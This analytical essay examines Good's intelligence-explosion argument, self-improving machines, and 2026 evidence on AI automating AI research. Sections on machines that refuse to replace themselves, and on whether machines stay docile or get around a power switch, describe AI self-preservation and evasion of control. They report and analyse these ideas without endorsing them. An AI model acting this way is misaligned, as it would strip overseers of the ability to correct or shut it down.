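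The theorem doesn't require the machine to start at human level, or to be a better designer than the people who made it. It guarantees that any change the machine makes will be a good one, but not that the machine will ever make a change. Schmidhuber accepts that some real improvements have no proof, and that in some environments the machine could never prove that any change was worthwhile, so it would stay as it was.

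Finding a proof could also take a very long time. The initial searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs according to their probability, and longer programs are less probable. If there are ten possible instructions, a particular program of twenty instructions has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and the searcher may take about 10²⁰ steps for each step of this program. At a billion steps a second, each step of the program would take about 3,200 years. Schmidhuber notes that some useful proofs may be easy, such as a proof that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worthwhile. The machine could then search faster, but it would have to find that first proof with the slow searcher.

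A Gödel machine that improves itself also need not become more intelligent. Schmidhuber imagines an environment where the greatest reward comes from pressing a lever repeatedly. The machine might quickly prove that it should abandon an elaborate problem-solving method and start pressing. In a later summary, *2006* (2007), he says that even a rewrite that destroys the proof searcher can be optimal. Such a rewrite would improve the machine by its own standard but remove its means of improving further.

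Schmidhuber is not worried by improvements that lack proofs, because he thinks humans couldn't do much with them either. He seems to dismiss them too quickly, since engineers often adopt a change because it did well in tests, and few of them could prove that it would always help. A machine that improved itself by testing might make more mistakes than a Gödel machine, but it could also find many improvements that a Gödel machine would have to ignore.

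Serious Science's lecture text *Gödel Machine* claims that these machines formalise Good's remarks on the intelligence explosion "in a certain sense". They make one kind of self-improvement precise, but they leave out Good's reason for expecting it, which was that the machine would far surpass every human designer. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers was cautious about Schmidhuber's claim that such machines were well on the way to an intelligence explosion, because implementation lagged far behind the theory.

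### Machines that build more complicated machines

Von Neumann had studied a similar threshold for complexity. According to *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024), he observed in the 1940s that the things people make generally don't produce anything as complex as themselves. Building a machine usually takes a more complicated machine, and *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) adds that building the most complicated ones ultimately takes humans. If every machine could build only simpler machines, each generation would be simpler than the last. Living things are an obvious exception, so von Neumann asked how complex a machine would have to be to escape this decline.

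Von Neumann's design for a self-copying machine has three parts and a description of them. Part A builds any machine from its description, part B copies any description, and part C controls the other two. If the machine holds a description of A + B + C, A builds a new set of the three parts and B copies the description. C attaches the copy to the new machine and releases it, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The new machine can then do the same. A computer file is much easier to copy, but unlike von Neumann's machine, it relies on a computer to do the copying.

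The machine first follows the description as instructions, then copies it as text. *From Idea to Reality* identifies this dual use as the step that avoids an infinite regress, in which the description would have to contain a description of itself, and so on.

We can get a more complicated offspring by giving the machine a description of A + B + C + D, where D is an additional part. The machine builds all four parts and passes on the longer description, so its offspring has a part the parent lacked. *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* attributes this possibility to part B, which can copy the description of any machine, however complicated. If a random change alters the description of D, later generations inherit the change, and natural selection can begin.

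So a machine can build something more complicated than itself without human help. But this doesn't show that the machine can design something more complicated, because the description of D came from outside or from a random change. In the same way, a builder with good plans can put up a building he could never have designed.

Complexity is also a poor measure of intelligence. Bacteria reproduce and evolve, but they don't design anything. Self-reproducing machines can vary enormously in size and still do the same things. Codd's version needed about 100,000,000 cells on a simulated grid, and Devore later reduced this to 94,794, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

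Being able to reproduce also doesn't guarantee that later machines will become more complicated. *Towards a Self-Replicating Turing Machine* (2023) describes a builder that can make all the parts it needs to reproduce, as well as the parts of a general-purpose computer. The paper adds little to what von Neumann said about whether such machines would evolve into more complicated ones, and compares its builder to "the primordial soup". Hall uses von Neumann's work only as an analogy, suggesting that a mind might be able to construct new concepts somewhat as a cell constructs new cells.

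In a 1964 paper, *The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction*, the logician John Myhill showed that a machine could produce a descendant able to prove more theorems than it could. That descendant could produce one able to prove still more, and so on without end.

For example, suppose a machine prints every theorem that follows from some true axioms of arithmetic. Gödel proved that such a system, if it is strong enough, can't prove its own consistency. But the machine can build a second machine with the same axioms plus one stating that those axioms are consistent. The second machine can prove everything the first can and at least one more theorem. It then builds a third machine by the same rule.

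This refutes any general claim that a machine can't produce its superior, at least where superiority means proving more theorems. It is compatible with Alexander's theorem, which applies only to designers who know that their machine is truthful. The first machine can't prove that the second is truthful, because that would mean proving its own axioms consistent.

However, the gains may be minor. Each machine adds its new axiom by following a fixed rule, without insight, and the axiom may not help with problems in physics or engineering. Someone who noticed the pattern could also add all the new axioms at once and make a machine that surpassed every machine in the series. A series of machines can therefore improve forever without reaching a level that another designer reaches in one step.

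### Two objections to machine designers

As Chalmers summarises it, Selmer Bringsjord's objection to him is that Turing-level systems can't create super-Turing ones, so a series that starts with ordinary AI can never reach superintelligence. A Turing-level system can compute only what an ordinary computer program could, given unlimited time and memory. A super-Turing system could also solve problems that no program can, such as determining for every program whether it will ever stop.

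If this were right, it would matter whether the first designer was a person or a machine. Bringsjord also argues that humans are super-Turing systems. If they are, people might be able to create machines that an ordinary computer could not. But his conclusion follows only if superintelligence has to be super-Turing. Chalmers replies that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all be Turing-level systems, even though they differ enormously in intelligence. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that humans are near the top of that class.

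Chalmers also thinks a Turing-level machine might be able to create a super-Turing one. The mathematical limit applies to a machine that has only its internal resources and its digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no computer can simulate, a machine might learn to manipulate them and build a super-Turing system from them. If human intelligence depends on such processes, engineers might also be able to use them in an artificial system.

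According to Chalmers, Igor Aleksander objected that people could not design a machine more intelligent than themselves unless they understood themselves completely and had a full theory of how the mind works. Chalmers replies that people could emulate a brain without much theory, and that learning and artificial evolution might lead to intelligence quite unlike ours. Designers who used those methods wouldn't need to understand themselves first.

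Aleksander's requirement might be easier for a machine to meet than for a person. A Gödel machine starts with a full description of its hardware and software, and Good planned to teach his machine how it was built. But a machine could have a complete description of itself without understanding it. A large neural network, for example, could have access to all its own parameters and still be unable to work out which ones to change. If complete self-knowledge requires such understanding, a machine may lack it just as people do, and would then have to improve itself by trial and error.

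### A machine that will not replace itself

A machine that could design its superior might not want to, because, as Good wrote in 1962, a selfish machine "might not wish to replace itself" with a much better one. He thought people could get round this by letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He returned to this idea in 1965, in his reply about the egotistical machine that acquires new equipment.

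This would work only if the machine regarded the improved version as itself. It might accept more memory but see a complete rewrite of its software as a kind of death. If it accepted only changes like added memory, it could grow for a long time without becoming a much better designer.

A Gödel machine would have no attachment to its original code unless its utility function gave it one. If it can prove that switching to entirely new code has better expected results than not switching, it will replace every line. If people gave it a utility function that rewarded the survival of its original software, it might reject every major change.

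A machine that didn't care about its own survival could still refuse to build a successor in order to protect its goals. Chalmers expects the values of AI systems to influence those of the systems they create, so a machine that valued scientific progress would tend to create successors that valued it too. But a machine that wasn't sure how a successor would turn out might prefer not to create one. Modifying itself would carry the same risk, because the modified machine might pursue different goals.

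Yudkowsky suggests that people who want a safe AI might have it prove that each change to itself preserves the important qualities of its design. He expects this would considerably delay some kinds of self-improvement and put the project at a disadvantage against less careful competitors.

Chalmers counts a refusal as a defeater, so it might prevent the explosion but would not affect the derivation. If the machine that refused were well below human level, people could probably alter it, build a more willing one or design the next machine themselves. These remedies would be much less reliable if the machine already surpassed humans, since Chalmers thinks such a machine might also be able to prevent others from creating a successor.

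## Who designs AI systems now, and must a machine surpass all of them together?

The derivation treats the humans who designed the first ultraintelligent machine as a single designer, H. But Good's definition compares the machine with individual people ("any man however clever"). Organisations design advanced machines, and they can design things that none of their members could alone. A machine might therefore be a better designer than any individual but a worse one than the laboratory that made it.

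Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world's best designer, working alone, could design a machine of intelligence level 60, while a laboratory of a hundred people, with its computers and software, could design one of level 120. The laboratory builds M, which has level 120 and can design machines up to level 90. M is far better at design than any individual, and we can assume that it also far surpasses every individual at everything else. M is then ultraintelligent in Good's sense, but the best machine it can design is 30 points below its own level.

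Humans designed M, so the human-designer premise is true here, but M cannot design a machine superior to itself. The derivation fails because line 1, d(H) ≥ q(M), is true only if H is the laboratory, whose capacity is 120, while line 2, d(M) > d(H), is true only if H is the individual, whose capacity is 60. Chalmers's version has the same gap, because an AI+ only has to be more intelligent than the most intelligent human.

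A defender could change the definition to require an ultraintelligent machine to far surpass every human organisation as well as every person. Line 2 would then be true of the laboratory by definition. But, as with the superteacher, making the inference safer this way also makes it harder to show that such a machine will ever exist. Good's guess about double the cost would also need a new defence, since he was thinking of a machine that surpassed individuals.

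### Why a laboratory can outdesign its best member

Designing an AI system takes many kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the maker of ChatGPT uses AI in its own research, lists some of them: thinking of improvements, writing tests of the model's performance, building the software for large experiments, catching bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and fitting the successful ideas into the main training run. A failure at any of these points can hold up everything else. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the technology, divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks.

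Specialists have a large advantage in work of this kind. If a project has ten steps and one brilliant generalist has a 90% chance of getting each step right, the project has a 35% chance of success. If ten specialists each have a 99% chance of getting their own step right, the project's chance rises to 90%. None of the specialists has to be more intelligent than the generalist.

Groups also accumulate things that outlast their members, such as code, instruments and records of failed experiments. A new employee can use a tool that took others ten years to build. This fits Hall's view that the scientific community might be able to improve AI without limit even if an average person could not.

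It also means that part of the laboratory's capacity of 120 comes from equipment and records that M could use too. With these, M would have to replace only the people's contribution.

Some of what people know may be hard to transfer to a machine. An editor's note to Good's 1962 essay suggests that human scientists might keep an advantage on very hard problems because they can get clues from experiences "not translatable into machine language". The editor was thinking of psychical research, but a more ordinary example could be an engineer's feel for when a training run is about to fail. If nobody has written this knowledge down, M could not get it from the laboratory's files.

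### Copies instead of colleagues

Even with equal tools, comparing one machine with a hundred people is odd, because the laboratory could run many copies of M. Good thought it would be economical for machines to communicate so closely that they could act as one. They would have an advantage over human committees, whose members have to use "the slow medium of speech". He expected the machines to suggest how to communicate, so he did not try to work it out himself, but he presumed they would be organised hierarchically.

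Spoken reports take up a lot of working time in a large group. If each of a hundred people gives the others a one-minute report, the meeting lasts 100 minutes and uses about 167 hours of working time. Machines that could take in a report a thousand times as fast would finish in six seconds, or they might skip the reports and share their working notes directly.

Whether a hundred copies could replace a hundred people depends on how much each extra copy adds to what the others can do. The table continues the laboratory example, again with invented numbers for design capacity.

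| Designer | Working alone | With the laboratory's tools | With the tools and 99 colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best individual | 60 | 85 | 120 |
| M, if copies help one another as much as people do | 90 | 115 | 150 |
| M, if copies add little to one another | 90 | 115 | 118 |

If the copies gain as much from working together as people do, they can design a machine of level 150, well above M's 120. If extra copies add little, even a hundred of them with all the laboratory's tools can design only a machine of level 118, just short of matching the laboratory or designing M's equal.

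Copies might add little because they have the same knowledge and make the same mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 10% of the errors in a design, together they miss only 1% when their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% when they have exactly the same blind spots. People could make the copies more varied by training them on different data or giving them different roles, but adding more copies would not by itself create this variety.

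*When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, gives some evidence that a different kind of reviewer is useful. Anthropic now has its AI system, Claude, check proposed changes to the company's code. In a retrospective test, Claude's review would have caught about a third of the bugs that had got past human engineers and caused incidents on the company's website.

Good noticed that if machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". A defender might therefore count the whole collection of copies as M, but that raises M's intelligence level as well as its design capacity. If a hundred linked copies count as a single machine of level 140, the laboratory has made a machine of level 140, and the collection must be able to design something above that level.

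AI companies already routinely run many copies of their systems. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. According to OpenAI, agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour by mid-August. Before June, their total running time had been less than the human total. These figures do not measure the quality of the work, so they do not show that the agents had become the better designers.

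### How much of the design work AI does

Anthropic publishes a measure of how far Claude has taken over the company's research and development. It uses a scale that Epoch AI devised for rating individual tasks, from 0, where people do not use AI, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, "leads", it does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result.

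Mint reports that Claude reached the "leads" level for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none was fully autonomous. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages.

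The 26% does not mean that Claude supplies a quarter of the laboratory's design capacity. A person still approves the results of work that Claude "leads", and the work it does not lead may include the most important decisions. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and notes that nobody yet knows which tasks AI would have to take over to set off an intelligence explosion. Some human tasks might disappear. For example, machines that could share information in other ways might never need to write a memo summarising their findings.

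OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. For now, people set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. High-level planning makes up a tiny fraction of what the agents write.

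The agents still need a good deal of help with longer tasks. In the six months before the report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, though they did not intervene in a large minority. An intervention does not prove that the agent would have failed without it, but it does mean that a person contributed to the success.

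AI's contribution appears much larger when measured by the share of code it writes. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, puts the share at more than 90% for September, citing the company's filing with the US securities regulator. In the three months to the end of September, the daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the average for 2024. But an engineer who decides what a program should do and rejects bad versions of it has helped to design it, even if AI wrote all the code.

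### Two cases of AI working on AI

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude can rewrite, run and time the code repeatedly, while the goal and the checks for correctness stay fixed. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

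The later model is a much better designer than the earlier one at this task. That supports monotonicity within a single family of systems, though only for a narrow task that a computer can score. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and that it should not be read as a real increase in training speed. Faster code produces a more intelligent machine only if someone uses the time it saves, for example to train for longer.

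A second experiment gave the agents more freedom. They worked on whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers took the weak supervisor's own performance as the minimum and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers as the maximum. A method's score was the proportion of this gap that it recovered. If the minimum were 60% and the maximum 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap.

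Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. Anthropic reports that a group of Claude agents working in parallel and sharing findings recovered 97%. They used 800 hours in total and about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves.

Two people working forty-hour weeks would have spent about 80 hours on the problem, a tenth of the agents' time, so the labour was not equal. The result does support the idea that copies can work together usefully. But the agents outperformed two researchers, not the whole laboratory. People at Anthropic had chosen the problem and written the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to the large models the company sells.

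Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude only what had happened up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged which step was better. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time.

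These were moments when people had chosen badly, so the test favours the models. Anthropic therefore also tested 127 moments when people had chosen well, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model whose suggestions were better in 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second would do better than the person in 42% overall. A team could do better than either the person or the model alone if it could tell when the model's suggestion was better and followed it only then.

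### What the machines add to the team

Comparing how well people design AI systems with and without machines' help would show how much the machines add. Removing the people would show whether the machines could do this alone. Most of the evidence concerns how much the machines add.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, objected that an earlier survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports had too small a sample and asked questions that were too coarse. It also noted that people find it difficult to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

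A later METR study, which Globaia lists as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* and dates to 5 November, looked at the pace of progress instead. According to *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular, METR concluded that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, but it was very unsure of that share too.

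If progress is 1.9 times as fast, as METR estimates from Anthropic's index of test results, 80% of the increase is about 0.7. Without that help, the pace would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one. This does not show how fast Anthropic's engineers would have worked with no AI at all, because they were already using it for part of the earlier period.

The study has other weaknesses, most of which METR pointed out. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and may exaggerate how much the models improved. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for supporting its conclusions, on the grounds that it could help competitors, so readers cannot check much of the assessment.

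Even so, the volume of code per engineer grew more than 45-fold, while progress only roughly doubled. Engineers may have written much of the extra code for tools and repairs they would otherwise have done without, and a laboratory can merge a lot of code without improving its models much.

The poll and METR's estimate can both be roughly right. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* distinguishes faster labour from faster research. It defines a 5-times speedup in labour as AI being as useful as having every employee run 5 times as fast. Research need not become 5 times as fast, because experiments still take time on computers. If labour took up 63% of each research cycle and computer runs the rest, making labour 4 times as fast would make the whole cycle only 1.9 times as fast.

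That definition assumes that a company spends as much on computing for AI assistance as on salaries. Rai reports that Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, first exceeded its monthly personnel costs, excluding shares, in April 2026. The value of this use rose more than 250-fold between January and September. Part of the difference between the laboratory in January and in September was therefore due to a much larger budget rather than Claude's skill.

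There is less evidence about what happens without people. Diario Popular reports that METR found Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants. Progress did not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that these might soon matter more. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an Anthropic study in which agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

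Waiting for people slows the agents down, but that doesn't show that the people are necessary. If they mostly wanted permission to continue, removing the people would make the agents about five times as fast with little loss. If the agents were waiting for someone to spot a mistake, removing the people could make the work worthless. To tell these cases apart, one would have to let the agents continue without an answer and compare the results.

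### The designer that the next machine must surpass

People and machines now design the next machine together, so the weaker designer W in the derivation must be the whole team. Let P be the people in a laboratory and M₁ the machine they already use. Together they design M₂, so d(P + M₁) ≥ q(M₂). There are then two ways to get a machine more intelligent than M₂.

If M₂ is a better designer than the entire team that made it, then d(M₂) > d(P + M₁) ≥ q(M₂), and M₂ can design its superior without people. This is the original derivation, with the mixed team in place of the humans. It requires M₂ to surpass the people working with M₁, not just the people alone or with their older tools.

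M₂ might instead be only a better assistant than M₁. If the people work better with M₂ than with M₁, then d(P + M₂) > d(P + M₁) ≥ q(M₂), and the new team can design a machine more intelligent than M₂. This holds even if M₂ is a worse designer than every person in the laboratory.

The table gives invented numbers for such a laboratory. Each machine's level equals the capacity of the team that designed it, and the people working with M₁ had a capacity of 120.

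| Machine | Intelligence level, q | Design capacity alone | Design capacity with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₂ | 120 | 90 | 130 |
| M₃ | 130 | 115 | 145 |
| M₄ | 145 | 150 | 155 |

M₂ and M₃ cannot design a better machine alone, but the laboratory keeps making progress because each is a better assistant than the one before. M₄ is the first machine that could continue by itself, since its capacity of 150 exceeds the 145 of the people working with M₃. The capacity a machine needs to continue by itself rises with each generation, because every new machine makes the team that designs the next one more capable.

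The current evidence fits the mixed series much better than a machine working alone. Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude helps to build the next, and METR's estimate suggests the help is substantial. METR also criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Epoch AI notes that, on some definitions, an intelligence explosion could start well before full automation.

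Anthropic goes further and argues that acceleration would compound even if Claude never became good at choosing research problems, because each person would direct far more work. By Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, if choosing directions takes 5% of the original work and gets no faster, research can never become more than 20 times as fast. Anthropic accepts that bottlenecks limit acceleration and says that human code review has already become one. Machines could keep improving at the faster pace, but that pace would stop increasing until people decided faster or let machines decide for them.

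The team that M₂ must surpass need not include everyone who helped create M₂. The laboratory may have bought chips that thousands of people at other companies designed and made. If M₂ can buy the same chips, it can treat them as equipment, as the laboratory did, and does not have to be better than those people at making them. But if M₂ had to do without the suppliers, it would have to replace their work as well as the laboratory's.

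A machine that surpasses the whole team can certainly design a better machine than itself, but a less capable machine might also be able to. A laboratory that can design machines up to level 120 might choose to build a cheap one of level 80. If that machine could design machines up to level 90, it could design a better machine than itself while remaining a much worse designer than the laboratory. The laboratory would learn little from this, because it could already have built a level 90 machine.

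A laboratory could test a machine against the whole team by asking linked copies of it to produce a successor without human help. The copies would get a fixed amount of computing and all the laboratory's code and records. People working with the previous machine would attempt the same task with the same resources. Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors is a small version of this test, except that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring method. In the full test, the copies would have to do both themselves.

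## Does human obsolescence still follow?

People could become obsolete in four senses: a machine might surpass them intellectually; machines might leave them far behind, with a gap that keeps growing; people might no longer need to invent anything; and the economy might no longer need their work. Good draws the first three conclusions in his paragraph on the intelligence explosion and touches on the fourth a little later.

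Any of these could be true without the others. A single ultraintelligent machine that was too expensive to copy would surpass every person but could do only a tiny part of the world's work, so most people would keep their jobs. Cheap machines no cleverer than ordinary clerks could put millions of clerks out of work without surpassing them.

### Surpassed, and left far behind

An ultraintelligent machine, by Good's definition, surpasses every human intellectually, regardless of who made it or whether anyone did. But this applies only once such a machine exists, and the comparison is with individuals rather than organisations.

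Good presents "left far behind" as a result of the explosion, but his definition already includes the word "far". In the earlier example, people at level 100 would be far behind the undesigned machine E, at level 200, as soon as it appeared, even without an explosion. An explosion would widen the gap, but that requires repeated improvement, which depends on both the machine's ability to design its first superior and the conditions for continued gains.

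The machine's origin matters more if we start with Chalmers's AI+, which need only be more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Suppose the first AI+ has an intelligence level of 101 and the most intelligent human has 100. If neither people nor the machine can make anything better, people will stay one point behind. To show that people will end up far behind, Chalmers needs the intelligence explosion, and in his restatement of Good's argument, its first step relies on a human designer.

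People might not stay at their present level either. If everyone had brain implants and kept up with the machines, the machines would far surpass today's humans but not the people alive at that time. Chalmers doubts this could last, because the biological part of an enhanced brain would probably limit its speed and perhaps its abilities.

Chalmers sees four possible places for humans in a world with AI+ or AI++: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Inferiority, in which people live alongside far more capable machines, is closest to what Good described. Chalmers suspects it may be unworkable, because the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster than people. Integration, through emulating or enhancing human brains, might let people survive as part of the new world, though he says this depends on whether an emulation would still be the same person.

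### The last invention

Good infers from the intelligence explosion that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", but he could have reached this conclusion without the explosion. Inventing is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine is by definition far better at it than any person. E could never design a machine better than itself, but it would still be better than anyone alive at inventing vaccines and bridges, and people could leave that work to it.

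But one machine might not be able to invent everything people want. If it made 1,000 inventions a year and people wanted 1,200, they would have to make the other 200 themselves or do without. Copies of the machine or more capable successors would remove the shortage. An intelligence explosion would therefore make Good's conclusion more secure, though the conclusion doesn't strictly require one.

If another machine designs the first ultraintelligent machine, the last invention people need to make comes before the ultraintelligent machine. In the line of machines described earlier, from P₁ through P₂ to the ultraintelligent machine U, the last one people have to invent is P₁. After that, they could give up AI design without preventing U.

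People might still have to invent other things after P₁. Suppose they finish P₁ in 2040 and U appears in 2045. P₁ and P₂ are excellent at designing machines but poor at biology, so until U appears, people are no longer needed to design AI but are still the best biologists available. If a new disease breaks out in 2043, people will have to develop the vaccine themselves, and it could be the last necessary human invention.

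If no one designed the machine, it may be hard to say which invention was the last. If U evolved in a computer, the last invention might be the program that ran the evolution. If a large network unexpectedly became ultraintelligent, the last invention might be a routine piece of networking equipment whose inventors would not have known it was important.

### "Docile enough to tell us"

Good's conclusion that an ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make also depends on his proviso that the machine must be docile. If a machine could cure every disease but refused to, people would still have to look for cures. If it was hostile, they would also need to invent defences against it. A machine that wasn't docile might prevent people from inventing anything else, but they would still need new inventions.

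Barrat points out that Good thought the machine would have to tell people how to control it. But a machine that honestly explains how to control it is already cooperating. People who couldn't work out the method themselves might also be unable to check it. They could test whether a switch cut off the machine's power, but a far cleverer machine might have a way around the switch that nobody had thought of. So people would need a reason to trust the machine before they took its advice, and the way they made it might provide one.

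Human design alone is a weak reason to think that the designers controlled the machine's values. Chalmers thinks people who programmed an AI directly could write in its values, for example by choosing the utility function it tries to maximise. If they produced it by learning or evolution, they would control only its starting state, the algorithm and the behaviour they rewarded. He finds evolution particularly worrying, because systems that evolved by maximising their own reproduction are not especially likely to defer to another species. The derivation counts training as design, so the human-designer premise could be true of a machine whose designers had little control over its values.

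An emulated brain has no designer, but Chalmers expects it to have much the same basic values as the person it came from, so its faults would at least be familiar. However, sharing human values would not make it docile, because an emulated person might care deeply about human life and still refuse to take orders.

If machines design their successors, each of them has to be docile, unless people can rely on an earlier machine to control the later ones. Chalmers gives the example of a crisis in which a machine might have to create a powerful successor immediately, with no time to get the successor's values right. Suppose each machine has a 99% chance of producing a docile successor. After the 49 generations in the earlier example of 10% gains, there would be only a 61% chance that every machine had been docile.

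A machine's high intelligence might also lead it to reject its makers' values. As Chalmers presents Immanuel Kant's view, a fully rational being is also fully moral. If intelligence brought rationality with it, very intelligent machines might be good whoever made them, but they would do what they thought right and so might not be docile. Chalmers leans towards David Hume's view that a system can have any values, however rational it is. If Hume is right, we can't infer from a machine's intelligence that it will be docile, and would need evidence about how people or other machines had shaped its goals.

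People could also try to build an AI that answers questions or carries out set tasks but has no goals of its own. Chalmers thinks such machines might be useful as a first step, but he expects autonomous ones sooner or later. Good had a similar idea in 1962, when he wrote that there should eventually be a single "oracle" under United Nations control. Simple robots would take orders from people, but their "brains" would probably be inside the main machines. In that case, the robots would obey people only as long as the main machines allowed it.

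### What Good expected to happen to people

Good wrote that human scientists "might have to take a back seat" just after saying that machines could tackle all the most difficult problems of science. Scientists would still have the easier ones. He expected unemployment to come instead from the efficient "low-grade robots" that the main machines would design, and he expected the end of disease to lead to overpopulation. He thought the main machines would have to make useful political and economic suggestions to compensate for the problems their existence had caused.

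In 1965, Good was less definite about what would happen to people. He valued an ultraintelligent machine so highly because it would give the human race "a good chance of surviving indefinitely", but he also mentioned "the opposite possibility, that the human race will become redundant". Since he contrasted redundancy with survival, he may have meant something worse than unemployment, but he did not explain. In the same passage, he used the word "obsolete" for the machine, asking whether it would be ethical to dismantle one that had become obsolete. In an intelligence explosion, this question would come up with each new generation of machines.

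Barrat's account of Good's later pessimism rests on the 1998 biographical note, which Good wrote in the third person when he received an award from the IEEE Computer Society. In the note, Good replaced "survival" with "extinction" and wrote that "we are lemmings" and that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

Barrat seems to be the only source for this text, which nobody appears to have published independently. He says nobody read it out at the ceremony, and that probably only Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for thirty years, knew it existed. She gave Barrat a copy after telling him Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. The two sentences from the 1965 paper that appear in Barrat's transcription match the original, which is some evidence that he copied the document accurately.

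Good had already raised the possibility of extermination in 1959, so Barrat overstates the change when he calls the note a "U-turn". The clearest change was in Good's view of international rivalry. In 1962, he suggested that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines would presumably decide to connect themselves into one. By 1998, he thought competition between countries would prevent people from stopping the machines.

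### One machine and ten people

A machine that is better than people at every kind of work would not necessarily make human work worthless. Economists explain this by comparative advantage, the principle that each worker should do the work that requires giving up the least other work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine can complete 100 designs or 100 inspections in a day, while a person can complete 1 design or 10 inspections. Every design needs one inspection before anyone can use it. The machine designs 100 times as fast as a person and inspects 10 times as fast. But the machine gives up one design for each inspection it does, while a person gives up only a tenth of a design, so people have a comparative advantage in inspecting.

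Working alone, the machine produces 50 inspected designs a day. If ten people take over the inspections, it can spend the whole day designing, and together they produce 100. Each person adds five designs a day, although a person working alone could produce less than one. The machine's owner gains by hiring people, even though the machine is better at both jobs.

If people can copy the machine cheaply, the ten inspectors quickly become less important.

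| Number of machines | Inspected designs without people | With ten people | Share the people add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 500 | 550 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 50,050 | 0.1% |

The people still have a comparative advantage in inspecting, and each still adds five designs a day. But that is only a tenth of what another copy of the machine would add, so no employer will pay a person more than a tenth of what a copy costs. If a copy costs $1,000 a day to run, a person can earn at most $100 a day, and that limit falls to $1 if the copy's cost falls to $10.

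Whether that makes people poorer depends on what they buy. An inspected design costs $20 when a copy costs $1,000 a day, and 20 cents when a copy costs $10 a day. A day's wage buys five designs in both cases. But if food and rent still cost $20 a day, people could live on the first wage ($100) and not on the second ($1). Comparative advantage implies that hiring people is profitable at some wage, but that wage might be too low to live on.

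The argument from comparative advantage also assumes that the two sides trade. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe an argument in which advanced AI is to humans as humans are to ants. Even a vastly superior AI would have opportunity costs, so it might gain from trading with humans. But taking their land could be more profitable than buying their labour. Chalmers similarly suggests that a powerful AI's laws might protect humans no better than human laws protect ants. The argument from trade therefore depends on docility too, or on property rights that the machines cannot ignore.

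### Wages when computers can do all the work

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to wages if computers could do every kind of valuable work and computing power grew without limit. He uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean the knowledge of how to make computers do all this work. AGI in this sense requires only that computers can replace human work, so it need not involve a machine that far surpasses humans.

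His model distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which growth depends on, from "supplementary" work. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, because without more energy the economy could keep growing only if energy became extremely expensive. Arts and crafts, though people value them, are probably supplementary, because the economy could keep growing without more of them.

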